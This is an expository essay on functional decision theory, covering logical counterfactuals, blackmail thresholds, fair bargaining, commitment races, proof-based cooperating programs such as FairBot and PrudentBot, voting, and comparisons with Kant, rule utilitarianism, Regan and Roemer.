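The best evidence against the strong claim comes from mathematics. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) discusses true and false statements that have impossible suppositions. No algorithm can solve the validity problem (whether a formula of standard logic holds under every interpretation) or the halting problem (whether a program eventually stops). It is true that if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, but false that an algorithm could then decide every truth of arithmetic. So some counterfactuals about impossible computations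 have definite answers, contrary to the usual account.

This refutes the idea that all such questions are empty, but it does not solve FDT's problem. Computability theorists can model the supposition without changing anything in arithmetic, by giving a program a hypothetical device that answers validity questions and asking what else the program could then do. FDT could similarly replace each call to Fiona's function with a device that returns "both boxes". That works when the predictor's program visibly calls her function, but it gives no answer when the predictor makes the forecast another way.

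To answer jessicata, a defender of FDT would have to give a rule that takes a description of the world and an output the function does not actually give, and determines what else would change. Since FDT is about functions, the rule could not depend on how a programmer writes the code. It would also have to give sensible answers however long the agent thinks, which means passing the tests of the two bills and the bridge. The defender could instead adopt Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that Fiona needs to answer only narrow questions about her predictors, but would then have to say which questions those are and give a rule for them. Pointing out that people manage well enough does not answer jessicata, because people may be using a simple model like the one in the pizza case, with no general rule behind it.

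### Which verdicts depend on a solution

Levinstein and Soares wrote that the classic problems can do without a theory of logical counterfactuals, while a full specification of FDT will need one, together with a theory of when two algorithms are similar. That seems right for most of the classic problems, though they do not all need the same amount of help:

| Verdict | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Take the $10, cooperate with an exact copy, take one box against an exact simulation | No logical counterfactuals, since a program that searches for proofs in order reaches the same choices |
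| Smoke, refuse to pay for the termite letter | Only the claim that the lesion and the termites do not depend on *F*, and CDT reaches both verdicts without it |
| Take one box against a 99% predictor, pay the driver, take one transparent box | A graph that someone draws by hand, with an arrow from *F* to the forecast |
| Cooperate with a similar reasoner, take one box against a psychologist, pay Omega over a digit of pi | An account of logical counterfactuals or of similarity, which nobody has |
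| FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem | A general account, since the claim covers problems for which nobody has drawn a graph |

The verdicts that need a graph are convincing only to people who already agree on its arrows. A causal theorist can accept that the forecast matches *F* and still deny that Fiona should set *F*, and solving the problem of logical counterfactuals would not change that. A solution would matter more to anyone who wanted to build an agent that follows FDT, because the agent would have to draw its own graphs for situations its designers had not foreseen, and the published formula doesn't include a method for drawing them.

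## Blackmail, bargaining and games against other kinds of agent

The last numbered dilemma in the 2017 paper, the mechanical blackmail problem, has a graph that is easy to draw. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once started, the program sends the agent a letter, and the only way to stop it is for the agent to send the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

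Carl and Eve pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she runs the program. Carl ignored the termite letter because paying would not have removed any termites, but paying the blackmailer stops the program.

Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona a graph with an arrow from *F*, her function's output on receiving the letter, to the blackmailer's forecast. If *F* is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and Fiona loses $1,000. If *F* is "refuse", the blackmailer doesn't run it, and Fiona gets no letter and loses nothing. Her function therefore outputs "refuse".

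### When Fiona pays

People often describe FDT as a theory that never gives in to threats, but whether Fiona refuses depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse, and suppose she always recognizes people who would pay. Fiona compares:

- Pay: she always gets the letter and loses $1,000.
- Refuse: she gets the letter with probability *e*, for an average loss of *e* × $1,000,000.

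Refusing is better if *e* is below 0.1%, and paying is better if it is above. In Yudkowsky and Soares's first example, *e* is 0.0009 (0.09%), so refusing costs $900 on average and Fiona refuses. They then say that she pays if *e* is 0.011%. This must be a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. An *e* of 0.11% would fit, since refusing would cost $1,100.

The threshold is the demand divided by the damage. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher threatens an AI stock trader with a virus that would cost it $150 million, and demands $100 million. A trader following FDT refuses unless the researcher wrongly expects payment more than two thirds of the time. The threshold is lower when a small demand is backed by a large threat, so such demands are much harder to resist.

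Fiona, too, pays a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting how they will respond, since refusing would not have prevented the threat. Suppose one blackmailer in 500 is like this, the others predict perfectly, and Fiona can't tell them apart. Refusing costs her an average of $2,000 per blackmailer and paying costs $1,000, so she pays all of them, including the 499 who would not have threatened her if she were someone who refuses.

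If *e* is 0.09% and a letter arrives, Fiona knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She still refuses, for the same disputed reason that she takes the left box in the Bomb problem.

### Whom Fiona cooperates with

Followers of FDT do not cooperate with everyone. In the copy dilemma, Fiona cooperates only if the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 0.1 percentage points higher when her function returns "cooperate" than when it returns "defect".

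| Other player | Cooperates if *F* is "cooperate" | Cooperates if *F* is "defect" | Fiona's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Never | Never | Defect, for $1,000 |
| Always cooperates | Always | Always | Defect, for $1,001,000 |
| Causal theorist | Never | Never | Defect, for $1,000 |
| Exact copy | Always | Never | Cooperate, for $1,000,000 |
| Follower of FDT with other goals | Depends on the graph | Depends on the graph | Depends on the graph |

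The causal theorist would defect even with a perfect forecast of Fiona's choice, because defecting earns him an extra $1,000 whatever the forecast is. Fiona therefore gains nothing by cooperating with him.

Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be the better choice even if the other player doesn't always match the agent's act. Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If the other player has a 90% chance of matching the agent's act, whichever act that is, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2. Cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. They also describe an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with programmers who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. The system has the same reason to cooperate only if the programmers cooperate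 when they predict that it will, since they could instead take advantage of it by defecting.

The last row of the table is harder. Suppose Fiona and Frank both follow FDT, but she is raising money for a hospital and he is raising money for an opera house. Their different goals give them separate variables, but whoever draws the graph could connect these, as with Mary and Norman, because Fiona and Frank reason the same way once the causes are swapped. Then both cooperate and each cause gets $1,000,000.

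This works because their positions in the game are identical. If there are several ways to cooperate, some better for the hospital and others better for the opera house, Fiona and Frank can agree that any of them is better than mutual defection and still disagree about which to choose.

### Splitting ten dollars

The simplest disagreement of this kind is over how to divide $10. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Carl would accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who can predict this will offer him no more. A responder who refuses anything below $5 will get $5 from a proposer who predicts this and wants a deal. But if the proposer sincerely believes that a fair split gives him $6, he may offer $4, and both will get nothing.

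Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer wants to keep *k* dollars, she accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*:

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always accepts | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83.3% of the time | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
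| $8 | 62.5% | Just under $5 | About $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

The proposer never does better by asking for more than $5, so the responder does not encourage greedy offers. If the proposer asks for more by honest mistake, they still usually make a deal.

Yudkowsky first described the idea without using chance, in the LessWrong post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. They therefore get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. Suppose the opponent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the agent cooperates in all four, which would give him 14 points and the agent 9. Yudkowsky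 thinks the agent should refuse, although 9 is better than 8, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will make the same offer. But it can accept a bargain that gives it 10 and the opponent 11. Both then get less than the fair 12, so the opponent gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness.

In response to the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution without penalties, in which each player gets whatever the other thinks it deserves. If both think they deserve $6 of the $10, each gets $4 and $2 is wasted. Another reader pointed out that what a player receives does not depend on how much it grants the other, so a slightly spiteful player could grant nothing without reducing its own share. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness removes this problem.

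The more basic difficulty is choosing the fair point. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution that supplies it, because there is no standard way to compare different agents' utilities. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that formalizes and generalizes the idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Players can then disagree about fairness, but someone still has to choose the sets.

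FDT does not determine the fair point. Against a proposer who predicts perfectly and would rather have a cent than nothing, Fiona's best policy is to refuse every offer below $9.99. He would foresee this and offer her $9.99. She has reason to ask for less only if some proposers would refuse such a deal, or if the proposer reasons as she does. Yudkowsky's rule is a proposal about how agents should treat each other, and a follower of FDT would adopt it only if she expected it to bring her more than other policies would.

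The rule also applies to blackmail. Suppose an agent pays 99.9% of the time and refuses otherwise, choosing at random so that the blackmailer knows the odds but can't predict the result. If she runs the program, she gains 0.999 × $1,000 and loses 0.001 × $1,000,000 on average, which leaves her $1 worse off. She therefore won't run it if she cares about her average result. If she runs it by mistake, the agent loses an average of $1,999, compared with $1,000,000 for someone who always refuses. An agent can therefore pay nearly every time without making blackmail profitable, but this doesn't work against a blackmailer who is willing to lose money.

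### Commitment races

Suppose each player can bind itself to a demand before the bargaining starts. If one visibly commits to taking $6, the other can only choose between $4 and nothing, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit to $6 before either sees the other's commitment, they demand $12 between them and get nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasts about AI, described the problem of "commitment races" in 2019. An agent in such a race may want to commit before thinking carefully, because it might discover that its opponent has already committed, which would give it a reason to yield. An updateless agent can ignore such discoveries, which protects it from an opponent who hoped to make it yield. But if both agents ignore what they learn about each other, neither yields and they end up in conflict.

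Proponents of these theories disagree about how serious the problem is. Some expect capable agents almost never to race to commit first, because committing to demand $6 is worthwhile only if the other side will yield. Against someone who follows Yudkowsky's rule, that commitment brings less than $5 on average, so there is no reason to rush into it.

This answer is less secure if some agents do yield. Suppose 10% of responders always accept $4 and the rest accept it just under 83.3% of the time. A player who demands $6 then averages about 0.1 × $6 + 0.9 × $5 = $5.10, which is more than the $5 from an even split. To prevent this, the others would have to accept less than 81.5% of the time. If half of all responders yielded, the others would have to accept less than 66.7% of the time. Yudkowsky made the point more generally in the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of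 fairness, while resisting exploitation*, saying that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't tempt everybody else to change their idea of fairness.

People who worry about commitment races add that agents may bind themselves before they have worked any of this out, or before they can check what others have done. Agents may also disagree about the fair point and each see the other as the aggressor. FDT does not resolve the disagreement, because it does not say which commitments an agent should treat as depending on its own policy. Fiona should take the $4 if her opponent would have demanded $6 whatever her function returned, but she should refuse if he committed only because he predicted that she would yield.

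### Programs that read each other's code

Such dependence is easier to study in programs, because each can read the other's code before it chooses. The simplest program that cooperates safely does so if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can exploit either of them. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 as a "program equilibrium", meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

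But this cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by the mathematician Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other copy defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs instead. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

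Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other and both defect. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. According to the theorem, if arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S is provable, FairBot will find a proof that its opponent cooperates and will cooperate, so S is true. Arithmetic can prove this from FairBot's code, so it can also prove S. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

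The result depends on what the program tries to prove. By the same argument, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against itself.

The two FairBots can have different code, written in different programming languages, and can even, within limits, use different sets of axioms. If arithmetic proves that both cooperate, then each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates too. Löb's theorem therefore applies to the sentence "both cooperate".

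### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. Their comic example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks they should return the favor by spreading it.

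Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both, and so does another PrudentBot.

The second test requires a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so for this test PrudentBot adds an axiom that arithmetic is consistent.

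With Hofstadter's payoffs, each program in the left column earns the following against the others:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $3 | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $5 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | $3 | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| PrudentBot | $5 | $1 | $3 | $3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but no program can do best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns $3 against it and PrudentBot earns $1. The researchers do not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of the best program that would exclude it.

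These programs are idealized, since they can search through proofs of any length, while a real program has to stop at some limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, and two FairBots with the same limit cooperate if the limit is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used a computer to check a proof of this kind of cooperation.

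### Searching for two proofs at once

The LessWrong writer who defended cooperation between the rival gangs' robots is dissatisfied with how these programs defect. FairBot defects only because its search for a proof has failed, so a working version needs a limit on that search. Also, if arithmetic were inconsistent, FairBot could prove anything and would cooperate with everyone, even DefectBot.

The alternative is a program that searches all proofs in order and stops at the first that establishes either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect". If arithmetic were inconsistent, the program's choice would depend on the search order. The difficulty is finding suitable meanings for the two sentences.

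transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, reported a first attempt on November 28, 2026. The program cooperates if it proves that there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation before it proves that it will itself cooperate. If it finds the second proof first, it defects. It cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot. But if arithmetic is consistent, it never finds the second proof first, so against DefectBot it runs forever. The writer called this a dead end, because the program has the fault that the new design was meant to remove.

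A second post came on December 3. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, gives a program that can defect. Its two sentences are:

- "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates.
- "I should defect" means that the opponent's defection has a proof that comes before any proof of the program's own defection.

This program cooperates with itself and actively defects against DefectBot, but it still cooperates with CooperateBot, so it matches FairBot rather than PrudentBot. The writer found the two sentences by brute force, using software that decides which statements about the order of proofs are valid, and admits having no rationale for them. The software ran out of time on the program's match against itself, and Anthropic's model Claude supplied the missing step.

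cousin_it (2026), in *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, another LessWrong post, takes on a different problem, the exponential time that an exhaustive search needs. In its design, each program builds the required proof directly from a template and then checks it, which takes far less time. The writer has not coded it. Unlike FairBot, a program of this kind is sensitive to small changes in its opponent's code, so programs that want to cooperate might have to publish partial proofs about themselves.

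### What the programs show about the theory

None of these programs follows FDT. FairBot follows one fixed rule, and its designers decided in advance that mutual cooperation was worth having. It doesn't compare expected utilities or set the output of a function. The theorems therefore don't depend on whether anyone can make sense of logical counterfactuals. This means that jessicata's objection to the formula for FDT doesn't affect them, but also that they don't show the formula works.

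They also don't favor FDT over CDT. Suppose Carl has to submit a program to play against FairBot. His choice of program *causes* FairBot to find a proof of cooperation or not, so he submits a program that cooperates. If he instead has to choose the move himself after FairBot has read a full description of him, he defects, and so does FairBot. Fiona cooperates in either case, provided FairBot can prove that she will. The two theories differ here in the same way as they do over precommitment.

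The programs do support FDT's defenders on the narrower point that players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being copies or trusting each other, for reasons that each can check. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical, and they warn against applying the results directly to people, governments or companies. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

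The proofs also don't solve the bargaining problem. In a game with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot can enforce any of them once both aim for the same one, but the proofs don't help them choose which. cousin_it describes such proofs as a "handshake" that confirms a joint strategy after the agents have negotiated it. Fiona and Frank could use one to guarantee their agreement, but they would first have to settle how much goes to the hospital and how much to the opera house.

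### Competing in a population

Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests FDT by having it compete against other decision theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. Topper argues that we should use whichever theory gets the most utility in practice, whatever its philosophical merits. Topper also reports that FDT performs well on classical game theory problems, and concludes that its potential for superiority is robust. The code is published.

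Results of this kind depend heavily on whether the agents can recognize each other. To see this, suppose a population contains only followers of FDT and CDT, who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs. Let *f* be the fraction who follow FDT.

If everyone can tell who follows which theory, followers of FDT cooperate with each other and defect against the rest. If they make up a fraction *f* of the population, they average $3 × *f* + $1 × (1 − *f*), or 1 + 2*f* dollars. Followers of CDT always end up in mutual defection and earn $1. FDT's followers earn more on average however rare they are, so if better-paid agents have more offspring, FDT spreads.

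If players can't tell which theory an opponent follows, a follower of FDT must make the same choice against everyone. Cooperating earns an average of $3 × *f*. Defecting earns $1, because followers of CDT defect anyway and the other followers of FDT would defect too. So followers of FDT cooperate if *f* is above a third. If half the population follows FDT, they average $1.50, while followers of CDT average $3, earning $5 from half of their opponents and $1 from the other half. CDT spreads until followers of FDT are down to a third of the population, at which point they defect as well and everyone earns $1.

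The followers of FDT choose correctly by their own standard, since defecting would have earned them $1 instead of $1.50. Their share of the population shrinks because selection favors agents who earn more than their neighbors, and their cooperation helps the followers of CDT more than it helps them. A follower of FDT who cared about her group's share of the next generation would have different utilities, and would defect.

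## The voting booth and rules for everyone

When players couldn't tell who followed which theory, cooperating benefited a follower of FDT only if enough of the others reasoned the same way. Voting raises the same issue, since one vote seldom matters unless many other people vote too.

Near the end of their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth. If all ten vote, each receives $1,000,000. Otherwise nobody receives anything.

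Carl votes only if he thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that all nine others will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the whole group follows CDT, and everyone knows this, none of them will vote. In a group that follows FDT, Fiona reasons that the others will conclude whatever she concludes. If their shared function returns "vote", all ten vote and she gains $999,000. If it returns "stay home", she gains nothing. So she votes, purely to get her own million dollars. Eve votes too, because her vote is evidence that the others will vote.

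Carl has a better defense here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where he defects whatever he expects of the other player. If he is convinced that the other nine will vote, he votes too, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this exception. He also votes if he thinks that each of the others, independently, has more than about a 46% chance of voting. Ten causal theorists could therefore all vote or all stay home, depending on what they expect of each other. FDT's advantage in this example is that its followers reach the good result without having to expect it beforehand.

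### When only some voters reason alike

Suppose that only some of the other nine share Fiona's decision function, and that each of the rest votes independently 40% of the time. If her function returns "stay home", nobody gets the prize. If it returns "vote", everyone who shares it votes, and she needs the independent voters to turn out as well:

| Others who share her function | Chance that all nine vote | Value of voting, before the $1,000 cost |
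|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4⁹, or 0.026% | $262 |
| 1 | 0.4⁸, or 0.066% | $655 |
| 2 | 0.4⁷, or 0.16% | $1,638 |
| 3 | 0.4⁶, or 0.41% | $4,096 |
| 9 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

She votes if at least two of the nine share her function.

Caring about the others can have the same effect. If Carl valued everybody's prize as much as his own, the total would be $10,000,000, and voting would be worth about $2,621 to him even if nobody shared his function. But ten altruistic causal theorists would still stay home if each were sure that nobody else would vote.

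In a national election, concern for others adds far more to the value of a vote than shared reasoning does. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 100 million residents. A vote is worth a thousandth of a cent to a selfish causal theorist and $1,000 to someone who cares equally about every resident. If a selfish follower of FDT shares her decision function with 1,000 other supporters of her candidate, the chance that they decide the result is about a thousand times higher, but her vote is still worth only about a cent. She would need about a million such supporters to make it worth $10.

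Even a million votes decided by the same reasoning might not change the result, because supporters of the other candidate may be reasoning in the same way. If both sides use the same decision function and it outputs "vote for my side," both candidates' totals rise, and only the difference between the two groups can change who wins.

Applying FDT to a real election requires knowing how many people on each side would stay home if this argument for voting failed. People who vote from habit or duty don't count, since they would turn out whatever Fiona's function returned. Statistics showing that similar people vote at similar rates aren't enough to establish that number, because a shared upbringing could produce the same pattern, as in the case of the predictor who asks for a home town.

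Laboratory experiments have mostly tested the causal account, in which people vote because they might decide the result. Duffy and Tavits found that participants were more likely to vote when they thought they were more likely to cast the deciding vote, though the relationship was less sharp than the theory predicts. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (2017), Agranov, Goeree and colleagues found that participants voted more the further ahead they expected their side to be. This fits poorly with the causal account, but it doesn't show that voters regard their decisions as shared, since they may just enjoy being on the winning side.

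### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested more directly whether people choose acts that indicate a good outcome but don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. The researchers told some of them that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told the others that they tolerate it less well. In both groups, tolerance changed in the direction that supposedly indicated a long life.

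In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates imagined voting in an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of students' notes on the paper, describes the setting as a fictional country with two parties, each with 4 million supporters, and 4 million independents. The students imagined that they supported Party A, and each read one of two theories about what would decide the election:

- The two parties' supporters will turn out at equal rates, so the independents will decide.
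- The independents are evenly split, so the party that gets more of its own supporters to vote will win.

A single vote has the same effect under both theories. But under the second, a student's decision to vote is a sign that like-minded people will also vote and that their party will win. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to believe that their decision would affect other supporters.

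Quattrone and Tversky called this belief the "voter's illusion". FDT doesn't support the belief, because Fiona doesn't think her vote causes anyone else's. It can still support voting if the other supporters decide by the same reasoning. The students' answers about an imagined election are weak evidence about real ones, since people who say they would vote may not.

The students seem to have acted on the correlation in both experiments, whether or not shared reasoning could explain it, which makes them look more like followers of EDT than of FDT. A person's heart doesn't depend on her decision function any more than the gene in the chewing-gum problem does, so Fiona would take her arm out of the water whenever she liked.

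Tversky later studied similar behavior with the psychologist Eldar Shafir. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), they reported that many participants in a prisoner's dilemma defected when they knew the other player's choice, whatever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", according to which anyone who would make the same choice whichever way a fact turned out should make that choice without knowing the fact. Shafir and Tversky called it "quasi-magical thinking" when people act as if they could influence an outcome but don't really believe they can.

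Fiona could behave this way without making a mistake by her own standard. Suppose her copy chooses without knowing her move. If she doesn't know the copy's move either, both run the same function on the same inputs, and she cooperates. If someone tells her that the copy has cooperated, her inputs are different, and the copy's choice no longer depends on what her function returns for them. She can then defect and keep the extra money. The pattern alone therefore isn't proof of an error, though this doesn't vindicate Shafir and Tversky's participants, who were playing against strangers.

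### Going to the gym

One person's choices at different times can also depend on each other. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, someone who hates exercise would value getting fit at $1,000,000, but it takes a few dozen weekly visits to the gym, and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. If getting fit takes 36 visits, going every week is worth $1,000,000 and skipping every week is worth $36,000. They say Carl always skips, because he thinks going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make his later selves go. Fiona sees that she will face the same decision next week. She expects that if her function returns "go" now, it will return "go" then, so she goes.

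Whether Carl skips depends on details the example leaves out. If he had exactly 36 weeks left, he would go in the last week, because a single visit would then bring him $1,000,000. Knowing this, he would go the week before too, and so on back to the first week. He keeps skipping only if no visit is decisive, for instance because he can always start next week. Even then, he goes today if going raises his chance of eventually getting fit by more than 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by starting a habit.

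Fiona, by contrast, has to decide when two weeks are alike. Her formula has a separate variable for each set of inputs, so if it is raining today, she could tell herself that skipping implies nothing about dry days. But every day is unusual in some way, and if every difference counts, today's decision is connected to no other. Choosing a policy helps. "Go unless it is my birthday" costs her almost nothing, while "go unless there is some excuse" leaves her with about $36,000.

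### Kant and the rule utilitarians

Immanuel Kant's test for moral principles has the same difficulty. It allows a person to act only on a principle that she could will to be a universal law. In one of Kant's examples, a man wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't will that everyone adopt his principle. But he could describe the principle so narrowly that only he would act on it, and then nothing would change if everybody adopted it. Defenders of the test have to say which descriptions count. The corresponding question in FDT is which other choices depend on the agent's function. This is meant to be a matter of fact, but nobody has a general way to settle it for people who reason only roughly alike.

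Kant's universal law covers all rational beings, including those who will ignore it, and the man's duty not to lie doesn't depend on what he wants or on whether others are honest. Fiona considers only the choices that depend on hers, and her goals can be anything. If she were selfish, she would make the false promise to a lender who couldn't predict her, as long as nobody's treatment of her depended on her function.

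Rule utilitarians hold that people should follow the rules that would be best for everyone's welfare if generally accepted. John Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist, defended a version that comes close to FDT. In his voting example, a desirable measure passes only if all of its supporters vote. Act utilitarians, who choose the act with the best effects given what others do, will each stay home if they doubt that the rest will vote. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians take the behavior of people outside their group as given but choose one rule for all of themselves, so they all vote. Act utilitarians are in effect causal theorists who care about everyone, while Harsanyi's agents are much like followers of FDT who have the same concern and share one decision function.

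### Regan's two buttons

The legal philosopher Donald Regan studied what happens when only some people comply. In the main example of Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, two people can each push a button, without communicating. The total benefit to the world is:

| | Other person pushes | Other person doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | 0 |
| Don't push | 0 | 6 |

Two act utilitarians may both refrain from pushing, and each will be right to do so given what the other does, though they would have gotten 10 if both had pushed. A person who follows the rule that would be best if everyone followed it will push, but if the other person doesn't, the result is 0 instead of 6.

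Regan wanted a theory to be "adaptable". The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) explains that the people who satisfy an adaptable theory, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Regan proved that no theory is adaptable if it only tells people which outward acts to perform, such as pushing, whatever their motives. Under his own theory, each person first works out who else is willing to cooperate, then does her part in that group's best plan. Two such people both push. If one of them faces a non-cooperator who doesn't push, she doesn't push either, and the outcome is worth 6.

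Fiona acts the same way if she wants the greatest total benefit. She pushes beside a copy, and doesn't push beside someone who will certainly refrain. If she is unsure, she pushes when the other person is more than 37.5% likely to push. But Regan's cooperators recognize each other by their motives, don't have to reason alike, and all want the same thing. Followers of FDT may have different goals, so FDT isn't adaptable in Regan's sense. Fiona and Frank can fail to agree on how to split the money between the hospital and the opera house. Even followers who share a goal can fail, like the thousand agents who break ties differently and end up with no volunteer.

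### Roemer's fishers

The economist John Roemer brought universal rules into game theory without requiring people to be moral. A standard player looks for her best strategy given what the others are playing, while Roemer's (2018) Kantian player looks for "the single strategy I would most like all of us to play". Roemer stresses that she cooperates because it is the best way to reach her own goal, not out of altruism.

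Suppose two people fish the same lake, and an hour of fishing earns $120 minus $1 for every hour the two fish in total. If each fishes for 40 hours, an hour earns $40 and each makes $1,600. Neither can make more by changing only their own hours. If each fishes for 30 hours, an hour earns $60 and each makes $1,800.

*Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer 2010) defines the equilibrium as a set of contributions that no player would want everyone to change by the same factor. Thirty hours each meets this definition, since raising or lowering both people's hours by the same percentage would leave both poorer. Roemer proved that these equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse.

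Fiona would also fish for 30 hours beside a copy of herself, but not beside Carl. If Carl knew she would fish for 30 hours, he would fish for 45 and make $2,025, leaving her with $1,350. Roemer's definition describes a group where everyone reasons in the Kantian way, and a lone Kantian among people who reason differently may lose money.

The definition also leaves room for bargaining. If one person fishes for 40 hours and the other for 20, an hour still earns $60, and neither wants to change both people's hours by the same factor. One makes $2,400 and the other $1,200. The problem grows when people's circumstances differ. Maniquet, an economist who has written on Roemer's work, notes that Kantian agents assume everyone will choose a "similar" action, and that what counts as "similar" depends on the context. Grillo (2026) points out that identical people contributing to a public good can imagine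 everyone giving the same amount, but people who differ need a criterion for when they are acting alike, which they can rely on only if they agree on it.

Here is how the theories compare:

| | Whose choices are covered | What the agent wants | When others don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | Those that depend on her function | Anything, including only her own gain | She doesn't count on them, and may defect |
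| Kant's universal law | All rational beings | To do her duty | Her duty is the same |
| Ordinary rule utilitarianism | Everyone | Everyone's welfare | She may follow the rule for nothing |
| Harsanyi | All rule utilitarians | Everyone's welfare | She takes their behavior as given |
| Regan | Everyone willing to cooperate | Everyone's welfare | She follows the best plan for the cooperators |
| Roemer | All players in the game | Her own payoff | She may lose money |

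### Drescher's moral reasons

Gary Drescher tried to derive moral reasons from self-interest and this kind of dependence. Cooperating with a twin is a narrow case, because two people are rarely in matching positions. In his 2009 talk, he pointed out that your choice to help a stranger may match a different person's choice to help you. He argued that this holds even if nobody learns what you did, and even if you have already received the help, which he compared to seeing the million in a transparent box.

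Suppose helping a stranded driver costs $100 and being rescued is worth $1,000. A stranger has already rescued Fiona, and she now passes another stranded driver. Carl, in her place, drives on unless he cares about the driver. Fiona decides without conditioning on having been rescued. If the people who might have rescued her share her decision function with probability *s*, and would otherwise have acted the same whatever it returned, then returning "help" gains her an expected *s* × $1,000 and costs $100. She stops if *s* is above 10%. Drescher linked this reasoning to the Golden Rule, and hoped it might indicate what values to want in an advanced AI, or to expect of one.

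He also admitted that his argument assumes perfectly rational people who know that the others are rational, which is Hofstadter's assumption of superrationality. He hoped that a weaker connection between ordinary people's choices would be enough, but knew of no satisfactory account of such a connection.

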